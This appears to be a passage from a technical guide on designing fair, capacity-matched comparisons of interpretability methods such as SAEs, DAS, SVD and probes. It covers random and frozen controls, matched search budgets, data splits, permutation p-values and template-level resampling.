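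### Random features as a control for selection

Frozen dictionaries test whether an SAE's features are special. A different control tests whether the researcher's selection from them is. *A Benchmarked Diagnostic for Sparse Decomposability of Dense Causal Subspaces*, a 2026 workshop paper, introduces *causal sparse distillation* for this purpose:

1. Train a DAS subspace that controls the variable of interest.
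2. Take an existing SAE and keep its dictionary fixed.
3. Find a small set of K features whose swaps reproduce the effects of swapping the DAS subspace.
4. Divide the score of these swaps by the DAS score to get the share recovered.
5. Repeat with K randomly chosen features.

On synthetic data with known answers, a version of the method identified exactly the right features even when misleading ones were correlated with them. In language models, the selected features outperformed random ones on some multiple-choice tasks. On RAVEL, however, random features could do as well, so a high recovered share there isn't evidence for the selected features in particular. At one site in a 27-billion-parameter model, DAS worked, but a small set of SAE features couldn't reproduce its effect.

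How the share is computed may explain part of the RAVEL result. With the Disentangle scores reported earlier, an intervention that did nothing would still get about 85% of the DAS score. Rescaling the scores so that random features score 0, as suggested earlier for SVD, would avoid this.

Random features may also be too inactive to be a fair control. With m = 73,728 and L0 = 160, a set of 16 random features has an average of only 16 × 160/73,728 ≈ 0.035 active features on a given input, so most swaps would change nothing. Usage-matched random features, described earlier, would be a stronger control.

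A companion paper, *Geometry, Not Scale Alone, Predicts Sparse Recovery of Causal Subspaces*, examines when a few features are enough. Two properties of the decoder, including how closely its best K directions align with the DAS subspace, predicted the recovered share with an R² of 0.89, compared with −2.00 for model size alone. A low recovered share may therefore mean that this SAE's dictionary has no directions near the DAS subspace, and another SAE might do better.

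### SAE probes against tuned ordinary probes

Kantamneni and colleagues built each SAE probe by selecting the K features whose average activation differed most between the two classes, then fitting a logistic regression to them. They used K = 16 and K = 128 on 113 classification datasets. The baselines were logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbors, boosted decision trees and a small neural network, all trained on the original activations.

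With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 datasets, but adding SAE probes to the available methods slightly lowered average test performance. SAE probes also didn't help when data was scarce, classes were unbalanced or labels were noisy, and they often generalized worse than logistic regression. One SAE feature identified the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 in French.

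Dictionary size made little difference to the SAE probes, while a higher L0 and a larger K both improved them. An SAE probe that loses at K = 16 might therefore have lost because K was too small, but SAE probes still trailed the baselines with K = 128 and dictionaries of up to a million features. The choice of layer may have favored the baselines, since Kantamneni and colleagues ran every test at the layer where the baselines did best.

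SAE probes and their baselines also have to read the same number of tokens. When both read only the last token, SAE probes won on 2.2% of datasets. Their win rate rose to 19.6% when they could combine features from every token. It fell to 8.7% when the baselines could also combine tokens, using a learned attention weighting, so more than half of the apparent wins had come from giving the SAE probes more text.

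A small K can be an advantage when some labels are wrong. In a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, the majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of the labels. On those sentences, a single SAE feature matched the vote more often than a 128-feature probe did, and logistic regression matched it least often. This may be because a classifier with few weights is less able to learn the annotators' mistakes. Across all sentences, the three classifiers were about equally accurate.

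### Steering and discovery

Defenders of SAEs point to tasks other than probing. On *AxBench*, a benchmark for making a model's answers include a given concept, prompting worked best, fine-tuning came second, and SAEs did worse than both. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that the benchmark used poorly chosen SAE features. When they selected features using labeled posts from Stack Exchange, SAE steering came close to the benchmark's score for LoRA fine-tuning, but not to its score for prompting.

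Jørgensen and Hansen also changed more than how features are selected. They chose a separate steering strength for each feature from 20 values, whereas *AxBench* used one strength for all. They then kept only the 50 best feature–label pairs, after discarding features that seemed unlikely to steer well. The concepts tested therefore depended partly on the SAE, while *AxBench* assigns them in advance. A matched test would give every method the same concepts, labeled examples and number of strengths to try.

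Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that the negative results for SAEs concern known concepts, and that SAEs are more useful for discovering unknown ones. In one example, researchers trained an SAE on text embeddings of news headlines, selected features that predicted how many readers engaged, and turned the features' descriptions into hypotheses. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than selecting from the embeddings directly, prompting a language model or using topic models.

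The three-way trade-off between budgets matters less here, because researchers can label headlines for a proposed concept directly and test it without the SAE. An unreliable feature can still lead them to a true hypothesis. Researchers should instead take the same number of hypotheses from each method and test them on new headlines. Adding a frozen SAE of the same size would show whether the useful hypotheses depend on learned features, or whether a large random dictionary with automatic descriptions would produce them too.

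## How is a capacity-controlled comparison designed from start to finish?

A researcher who has already seen the scores can usually find a value of k, a layer or a baseline that favors one method. Most decisions therefore have to come before the first result:

1. State the claim and the result that would count against it.
2. List each method's budgets: directions, trained parameters, supervision, objective and tuning.
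3. Decide which budgets to match and which to measure.
4. Choose the values of k.
5. Choose the controls.
6. Fix the tuning budget, for the controls as well as the methods.
7. Split the data.
8. Test the differences.
9. Report every result, including the unfavorable ones.

### The claim and the budgets

One example comparison uses a language model with 2,048-dimensional activations and prompts such as "Anna lives in Lima. Anna's home city is". The source prompt names a different city, and the hypothesis predicts that a swap will make the model answer with that city. There are 20 cities and 200 sentence templates, and each template is used for both prompts in 20 pairs.

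The researcher fixes one layer and token position in advance and claims that, on new sentences, directions chosen by DAS carry the city better than the same number (k) of directions of greatest variance. A DAS lead of less than 5 points at every k would count against this claim.

The design compares top-k SVD, label-selected principal components, DAS and random subspaces. Selection picks k of the first 256 components:

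| k | Degrees of freedom in DAS | Possible selections of components | Average share of squared length in a random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,047 | 2⁸ | 0.05% |
| 4 | 8,176 | about 2²⁷ | 0.2% |
| 16 | 32,512 | about 2⁸³ | 0.8% |
| 64 | 126,976 | about 2²⁰⁴ | 3.1% |

All four methods use the same k, layer, token position and pairs. SVD and DAS differ in supervision and objective because the claim is about that difference. Label-selected components help separate the effect of supervision from that of capacity.

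Capacity can't be matched here because top-k SVD isn't fitted to the labels. The researcher can instead measure it by training DAS and the selection method on shuffled targets and recording how well each fits the training pairs.

### Why k needs a sweep

A conclusion can reverse when the rank changes by one. Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, studied whether removing the subspace for one category of refusal, such as refusing to reproduce copyrighted text, also affects other categories. They measured the change in the model's log odds of refusing. For one layer of Gemma-2-9B, the average sizes of the changes were:

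| Rank removed | Change in the target category | Change in other categories | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 3.8 | 1.13 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 5.1 | 0.82 |

The intervention mostly affects its target at rank 1, but at rank 3 it affects other categories more than the target. Results at a single rank would not have shown this trend. Sharma and colleagues chose rank 2 as a compromise.

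A second rank in the same study affects a different conclusion. Before measuring how much the category subspaces overlap, Sharma and colleagues removed a "decision subspace" related to the choice between refusing and complying. They then asked whether categories with more overlap affect each other more. These are the correlations between overlap and effect size:

| Rank of the decision subspace | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
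|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.06 | −0.04 |

In Llama, a moderate correlation disappears by rank 4. The sign changes only in Mistral at rank 4, where the correlation is close to zero. The interventions didn't use the decision subspace, so the effect sizes are identical in every column, and the correlations change only because the measured overlap changes.

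The city example uses k = 1, 4, 16 and 64. If DAS led only at k = 4, its advantage would be needing fewer directions. If it led at every k, SVD would probably be missing some relevant directions altogether.

### Controls, including the strongest surface baseline

The city example needs four references: random subspaces, shuffled targets, an untrained copy of the network and whole-state patching.

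Claims about what a probe can detect need another control, because the text alone may be enough to predict the label. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) examines probes used to detect whether a benchmark's questions were in a model's training data. Such a probe learns to separate suspect questions from reference questions, but could succeed just because the two sets differ in topic or style.

Braun's control is the strongest classifier one can build without the model's own processing. It combines averaged token embeddings, character sequences, simple counts such as length and punctuation, and the likelihood of the text under an unrelated model. It uses the same probe type, data folds and random seeds as the activation probe. The *excess separability* is the activation probe's accuracy minus the control's.

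This control needs matching too. Braun simulated 96-dimensional activations with no contamination and tested the largest excess over all layers, at a nominal error rate of 5%:

| Dimensions in the control | Control accuracy | False reports of contamination |
|---|---|---|
| 96 | 65.2% | 3.0% |
| 400 | 60.9% | 53.0% |
| 1,200 | 57.0% | 98.8% |

Adding surface features to a control can make it easier to beat, because the larger control has more weights to estimate from the same few hundred examples and so is less accurate on held-out items. Subtracting this lower accuracy from the method's accuracy then overstates the method's advantage. One remedy is to try several control sizes and keep the one with the best validation accuracy.

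Braun instead compares layers, using weights that sum to zero so that the control's accuracy cancels out. The resulting claim is about how separability varies with depth, not how large it is. The number of examples has to match as well. In one simulation, estimating the baseline from half as many examples raised the false-positive rate from 6.7% to 21.7%.

For the city prompts, a text classifier could look up the city's name, so even a probe that read the city perfectly would not show what the model had computed. The swap experiment avoids this problem because it tests how the swap affects the answer.

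### Giving the control the same search

Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, show how much a search can add to a control's score. They grouped features of Gemma-2-2B by concept and swapped groups to change the model's answer, for instance to the founder of a different company. For each pair, they tried seven combinations of three concept groups at a default strength, searched for a better strength when a swap failed, and kept the best result.

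The random control used the same number of features in each layer as the labeled groups, the same rule, and the same search over strengths, and it kept the best of three draws. On the company prompts, its success rate was 7.6%, compared with 0.5% for a single untuned draw and 41.7% for the labeled groups.

The same rule applied to both, but the method had 14 candidates (seven combinations at two settings) and the control had six (three draws at two settings). If random candidates succeeded independently and equally often, a search over 14 of them would succeed on about 17% of pairs. That is far below 41.7%, so the unequal search doesn't explain the result, though it exaggerates the gap.

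A control can also score too high because it uses information from the method being tested. Birardi and Paulo built a second control from the features with the most influence on the output and tested it on prompts about state capitals. An early version used the method's concept labels to choose which subsets to swap. With 21, 100 and 200 features, it succeeded for 63%, 69% and 82% of the starting states, compared with 82% for the method itself. Without the labels, the control's rates fell to 6%, 12% and 2%.

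The correction removed two of the control's advantages, its use of information from the method and its search over seven subsets. Trying seven subsets chosen without labels would have removed only the first.

In the city example, the researcher trains nine candidates per trained method at each k, using three learning rates with three restarts each. For each random control, the researcher takes nine draws and keeps the one with the best validation score. If the scores of random draws are roughly normal, the best of nine will be about 1.5 standard deviations above average on the validation pairs. SVD has only two natural settings, activations or differences between paired activations, so the researcher reports both.

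| Method | Candidates at each k | Total over four values of k |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k SVD | 2, both reported | 2 decompositions, no training |
| Selected components | 9 | 36 training runs |
| DAS | 9 | 36 training runs |
| Random subspaces | 99 controls with 9 draws each | 3,564 draws, no training |

Repeating the 72 training runs once with shuffled targets and once on an untrained copy brings the total to 216.

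### Splitting the data

Birardi and Paulo picked the best candidate for each pair after seeing which ones worked on it, so their 41.7% is the share of pairs for which at least one candidate works. With one fixed setting for all pairs, the method's success rate was 23.5%. Giving the control a similar search makes the comparison fairer, but 41.7% still doesn't estimate how often the method would succeed on a new pair. To estimate that, the researcher has to choose the setting on one set of pairs and measure success on another.

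The city example divides the templates 60/20/20, the same proportions that Sharma and colleagues used for their prompts:

| Set | Templates | Pairs | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 120 | 2,400 | compute the SVD, select components, train DAS |
| Validation | 40 | 800 | choose learning rates, restarts and random draws |
| Test | 40 | 800 | compute the reported scores, once |

Splitting individual pairs at random would put the same sentence patterns in all three sets. SVD also has to use only the training templates, even though it needs no labels. A stricter version would also hold out some of the cities.

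Researchers should use the validation set to choose the best layer or the best k. Suppose a method has a true IIA of 50% at each of 16 layers. With 800 independent test pairs, each measured score has a standard error of 1.8 points. If the errors at different layers are independent, the highest of the 16 scores will be about 3 points too high on average. The score of a method tested at only one layer doesn't have this upward bias.

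### From random draws to a p-value

The 99 random controls at each k form a *null distribution*, the range of scores to expect if the tested subspace were no better than a random one. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high) / (1 + N),

where N is the number of controls. If 2 of 99 controls match or beat DAS, p = 3/100 = 0.03. If none do, p = 0.01, and no result can give a lower value with 99 controls.

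The added 1 counts the observed result as one of the possible draws. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) gives conditions under which this formula is exact for permutation tests. Many programs leave out the 1. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) reports that, as a result, most published permutation p-values are too low by about 1/N. Some are exactly zero, which can't be justified with a finite number of draws.

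Testing four values of k gives four chances of a false positive. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.0125. Ninety-nine controls are enough to reach that threshold, but 19 are not. If the researcher also scanned 16 layers, there would be 64 tests, and each would need at least 1,279 controls.

A less demanding solution is to repeat the selection within the null distribution. If the researcher reports the best layer for DAS, they also use the best layer for each random control, so there is only one test. Braun describes this approach for the maximum over layers.

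A small number of random draws can still be informative when the effect is very large. Sharma and colleagues compared their subspaces with only 15 random ones per layer, so the p-value for a layer couldn't fall below 0.0625. But the learned subspaces had average effects 147 to 319 times as large as the random ones, and variation between draws is unlikely to explain so large a difference. As with other rank-matched controls, it remains unclear how much of the activation each subspace removed.

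Random subspaces involve no training, so building a null distribution for the whole method requires rerunning that method. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) does this for linear probes, which take little compute to retrain, using 100 randomly initialized copies of the network.

On movie reviews, probes on every layer of BERT predicted sentiment well above chance, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better. The other layers may still contain this information, because much of it is already in the token embeddings and survives processing by random layers.

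A third experiment kept the trained embeddings of Pythia-160M and randomized only the later layers; randomizing the embeddings too would have tested a different claim. A probe predicted the location of a named place with an R² of about 0.45 from the embeddings alone and about 0.38 after the random layers. The trained model's final layers did significantly better than the random ones, which is evidence that training added something to the embeddings.

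Braun found a shortcut for *ridge regression*, a linear probe with a penalty on large weights. Its predictions are a fixed matrix multiplied by the labels, so the researcher can compute the matrix once and apply it to each permutation of the labels. In one case, 2,000 permutations took 2.4 seconds, compared with a projected 1.9 hours for refitting the probe each time.

DAS has no such shortcut, so 19 shuffled-target repetitions over the four values of k would take 684 training runs with the full search, and the lowest possible p-value would still be 0.05. A single repetition helps describe capacity but isn't a significance test.

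### Comparing two methods on related pairs

The claim is mainly about DAS and SVD, so beating random subspaces isn't enough. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) recommends a paired test, like the earlier one for probes, with the same sampled pairs for both methods.

For planning, Asiaee gives a conservative sample size that applies to any score between 0 and 1. To estimate an average to within ε with confidence 1 − δ, one needs

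n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

independent pairs. At 95% confidence, this is 738 pairs for a margin of 5 points and 4,612 for a margin of 2 points. By the same formula, the 800 test pairs give a margin of 4.8 points for one method's IIA.

This margin is valid only if the researcher fixes the number of pairs in advance. Someone who checks after every pair and stops when the result looks good has many chances to be misled. Asiaee's simplest method for allowing such checks widens the margin at 800 pairs to 10.5 points. Looking at the test set only once avoids this widening.

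The bigger problem in the city example is that the pairs aren't independent. If a template has an unusual word order, a swap may fail on all 20 of its pairs. When pairs from the same template have a correlation of 0.2, the variance of the average grows by a factor of

1 + (20 − 1) × 0.2 = 4.8.

The 800 pairs are then equivalent to only about 167 independent pairs, which raises the standard error at an IIA of 50% from 1.8 to 3.9 percentage points.

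Resampling whole templates accounts for this:

1. Draw 40 test templates with replacement.
2. Keep all 20 pairs from each template drawn, with the scores of both methods.
3. Compute the difference in IIA.
4. Repeat 10,000 times and take the middle 95% of the differences.

Resampling single pairs would treat 20 versions of one sentence as 20 separate pieces of evidence and make the interval too narrow.

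Even the correct interval treats the trained subspace as fixed, so it describes how this DAS subspace would perform on other templates but not how much a newly trained one would differ. In Braun's simulations, a resampling test that kept the fitted probe fixed gave false positives up to 8.7% of the time, compared with 2% to 2.5% for a permutation test that refitted it. To include this variation for DAS, the researcher would have to resample the training templates and retrain for at least one value of k.

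The choice of interval can also change the conclusion. In one of Asiaee's experiments, two ways of simplifying an image classifier differed by 3.3 points. The simple interval had a margin of 6.7 points and included zero, while one that adapts to the observed variance had a margin of 1.6 points and excluded zero. The researcher should therefore choose the kind of interval before seeing the results.

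A baseline estimated from data has its own error. Braun obtained a p-value of 0.0075 when treating an estimated baseline as exact. When Braun accounted for the baseline's variation across random splits, the p-value rose to 0.0745, and Braun did not report contamination.

### The results table

Barez and colleagues call for standard evaluation protocols and reporting practices because interpretability methods use incompatible metrics. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that papers typically report IIA, a common metric, as a single number, although it depends on a finite sample of pairs and often on a random search. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) warns that unstable point estimates can create unjustified confidence in a model's safety.

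For the city example, the researcher can draw up this table before training anything:

| | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 16 | k = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k SVD of activations: test IIA and interval | | | | |
| Top-k SVD of paired differences: test IIA and interval | | | | |
| Selected components: test IIA and interval | | | | |
| DAS: test IIA and interval | | | | |
| Random controls: median and 95th percentile | | | | |
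| DAS against random controls: p-value | | | | |
| DAS minus each SVD version: differences and intervals | | | | |
| DAS minus selected components: difference and interval | | | | |
| DAS with shuffled targets: training IIA | | | | |
| DAS on the untrained copy: test IIA | | | | |
| DAS effect divided by whole-state effect | | | | |

The whole-state IIA is a single number because the intervention always replaces all 2,048 dimensions. The report should also give the number of candidates each method tried and their validation scores, so readers can see whether the best run was typical.

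### What to match for other claims

The city example tests one kind of claim. Others need different matches:

| Claim | What to match | What may differ | Most useful control |
|---|---|---|---|
| The activations contain a property | labeled examples, tuning and control size | probe capacity, if the aim is to detect any trace | random labels and a surface-feature classifier |
| The encoding is nonlinear | activations, examples, tuning and control-task accuracy | number of parameters | a control task for the same model and layer |
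| One layer makes a property easier to read than another | probe family, capacity limit and examples | the information in the input embeddings, if measured separately | the embeddings as a baseline |
| The network uses a subspace | k, layer, position, pairs and size of the change | probe parameters | random subspaces with similar usage, and whole-state patching |
| DAS finds better directions than SVD | k, layer, position, pairs and search | supervision and objective | label-selected components |
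| A nonlinear map reveals an algorithm | k, depth and width of the map, pairs and tuning | the network's weights | the same map trained on an untrained network |
| An SAE learned useful features | dictionary size, active features, selected features and tokens read | the training of the dictionary | a frozen or random dictionary |
| A detector is better in practice | labeled data, tuning, running cost and false-alarm rate | capacity, number of directions and linearity | the best existing detector |

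The last row drops capacity matching because a practical detector may do some of the computation itself. Suppose a company is choosing between a linear probe, a nonlinear probe and a separate text classifier to detect dangerous requests. Each candidate should get the same labeled requests, the same tuning effort and the same limit on computing time per request. A probe on a model that is already running may add almost no computation, while a separate classifier has to process the text again, so parameter counts would be a poor measure of the computation each candidate adds.

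In this setting, Braun's surface-feature classifier becomes a candidate detector. If it detects as many dangerous requests at the same cost, the company has no practical reason to read the activations. The company should test all candidates on requests from new sources, because a high-capacity detector can learn the style of one dataset.

The statistical steps still apply. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts practical usefulness as a goal but points out that a benchmark without a null distribution or a margin of error can produce false discoveries. If a detector raises 10 false alarms on 1,000 harmless requests, its true false-alarm rate could plausibly be from 0.5% to 1.8%. A rival detector that raises 14 false alarms on a separate sample of the same size may be just as good.
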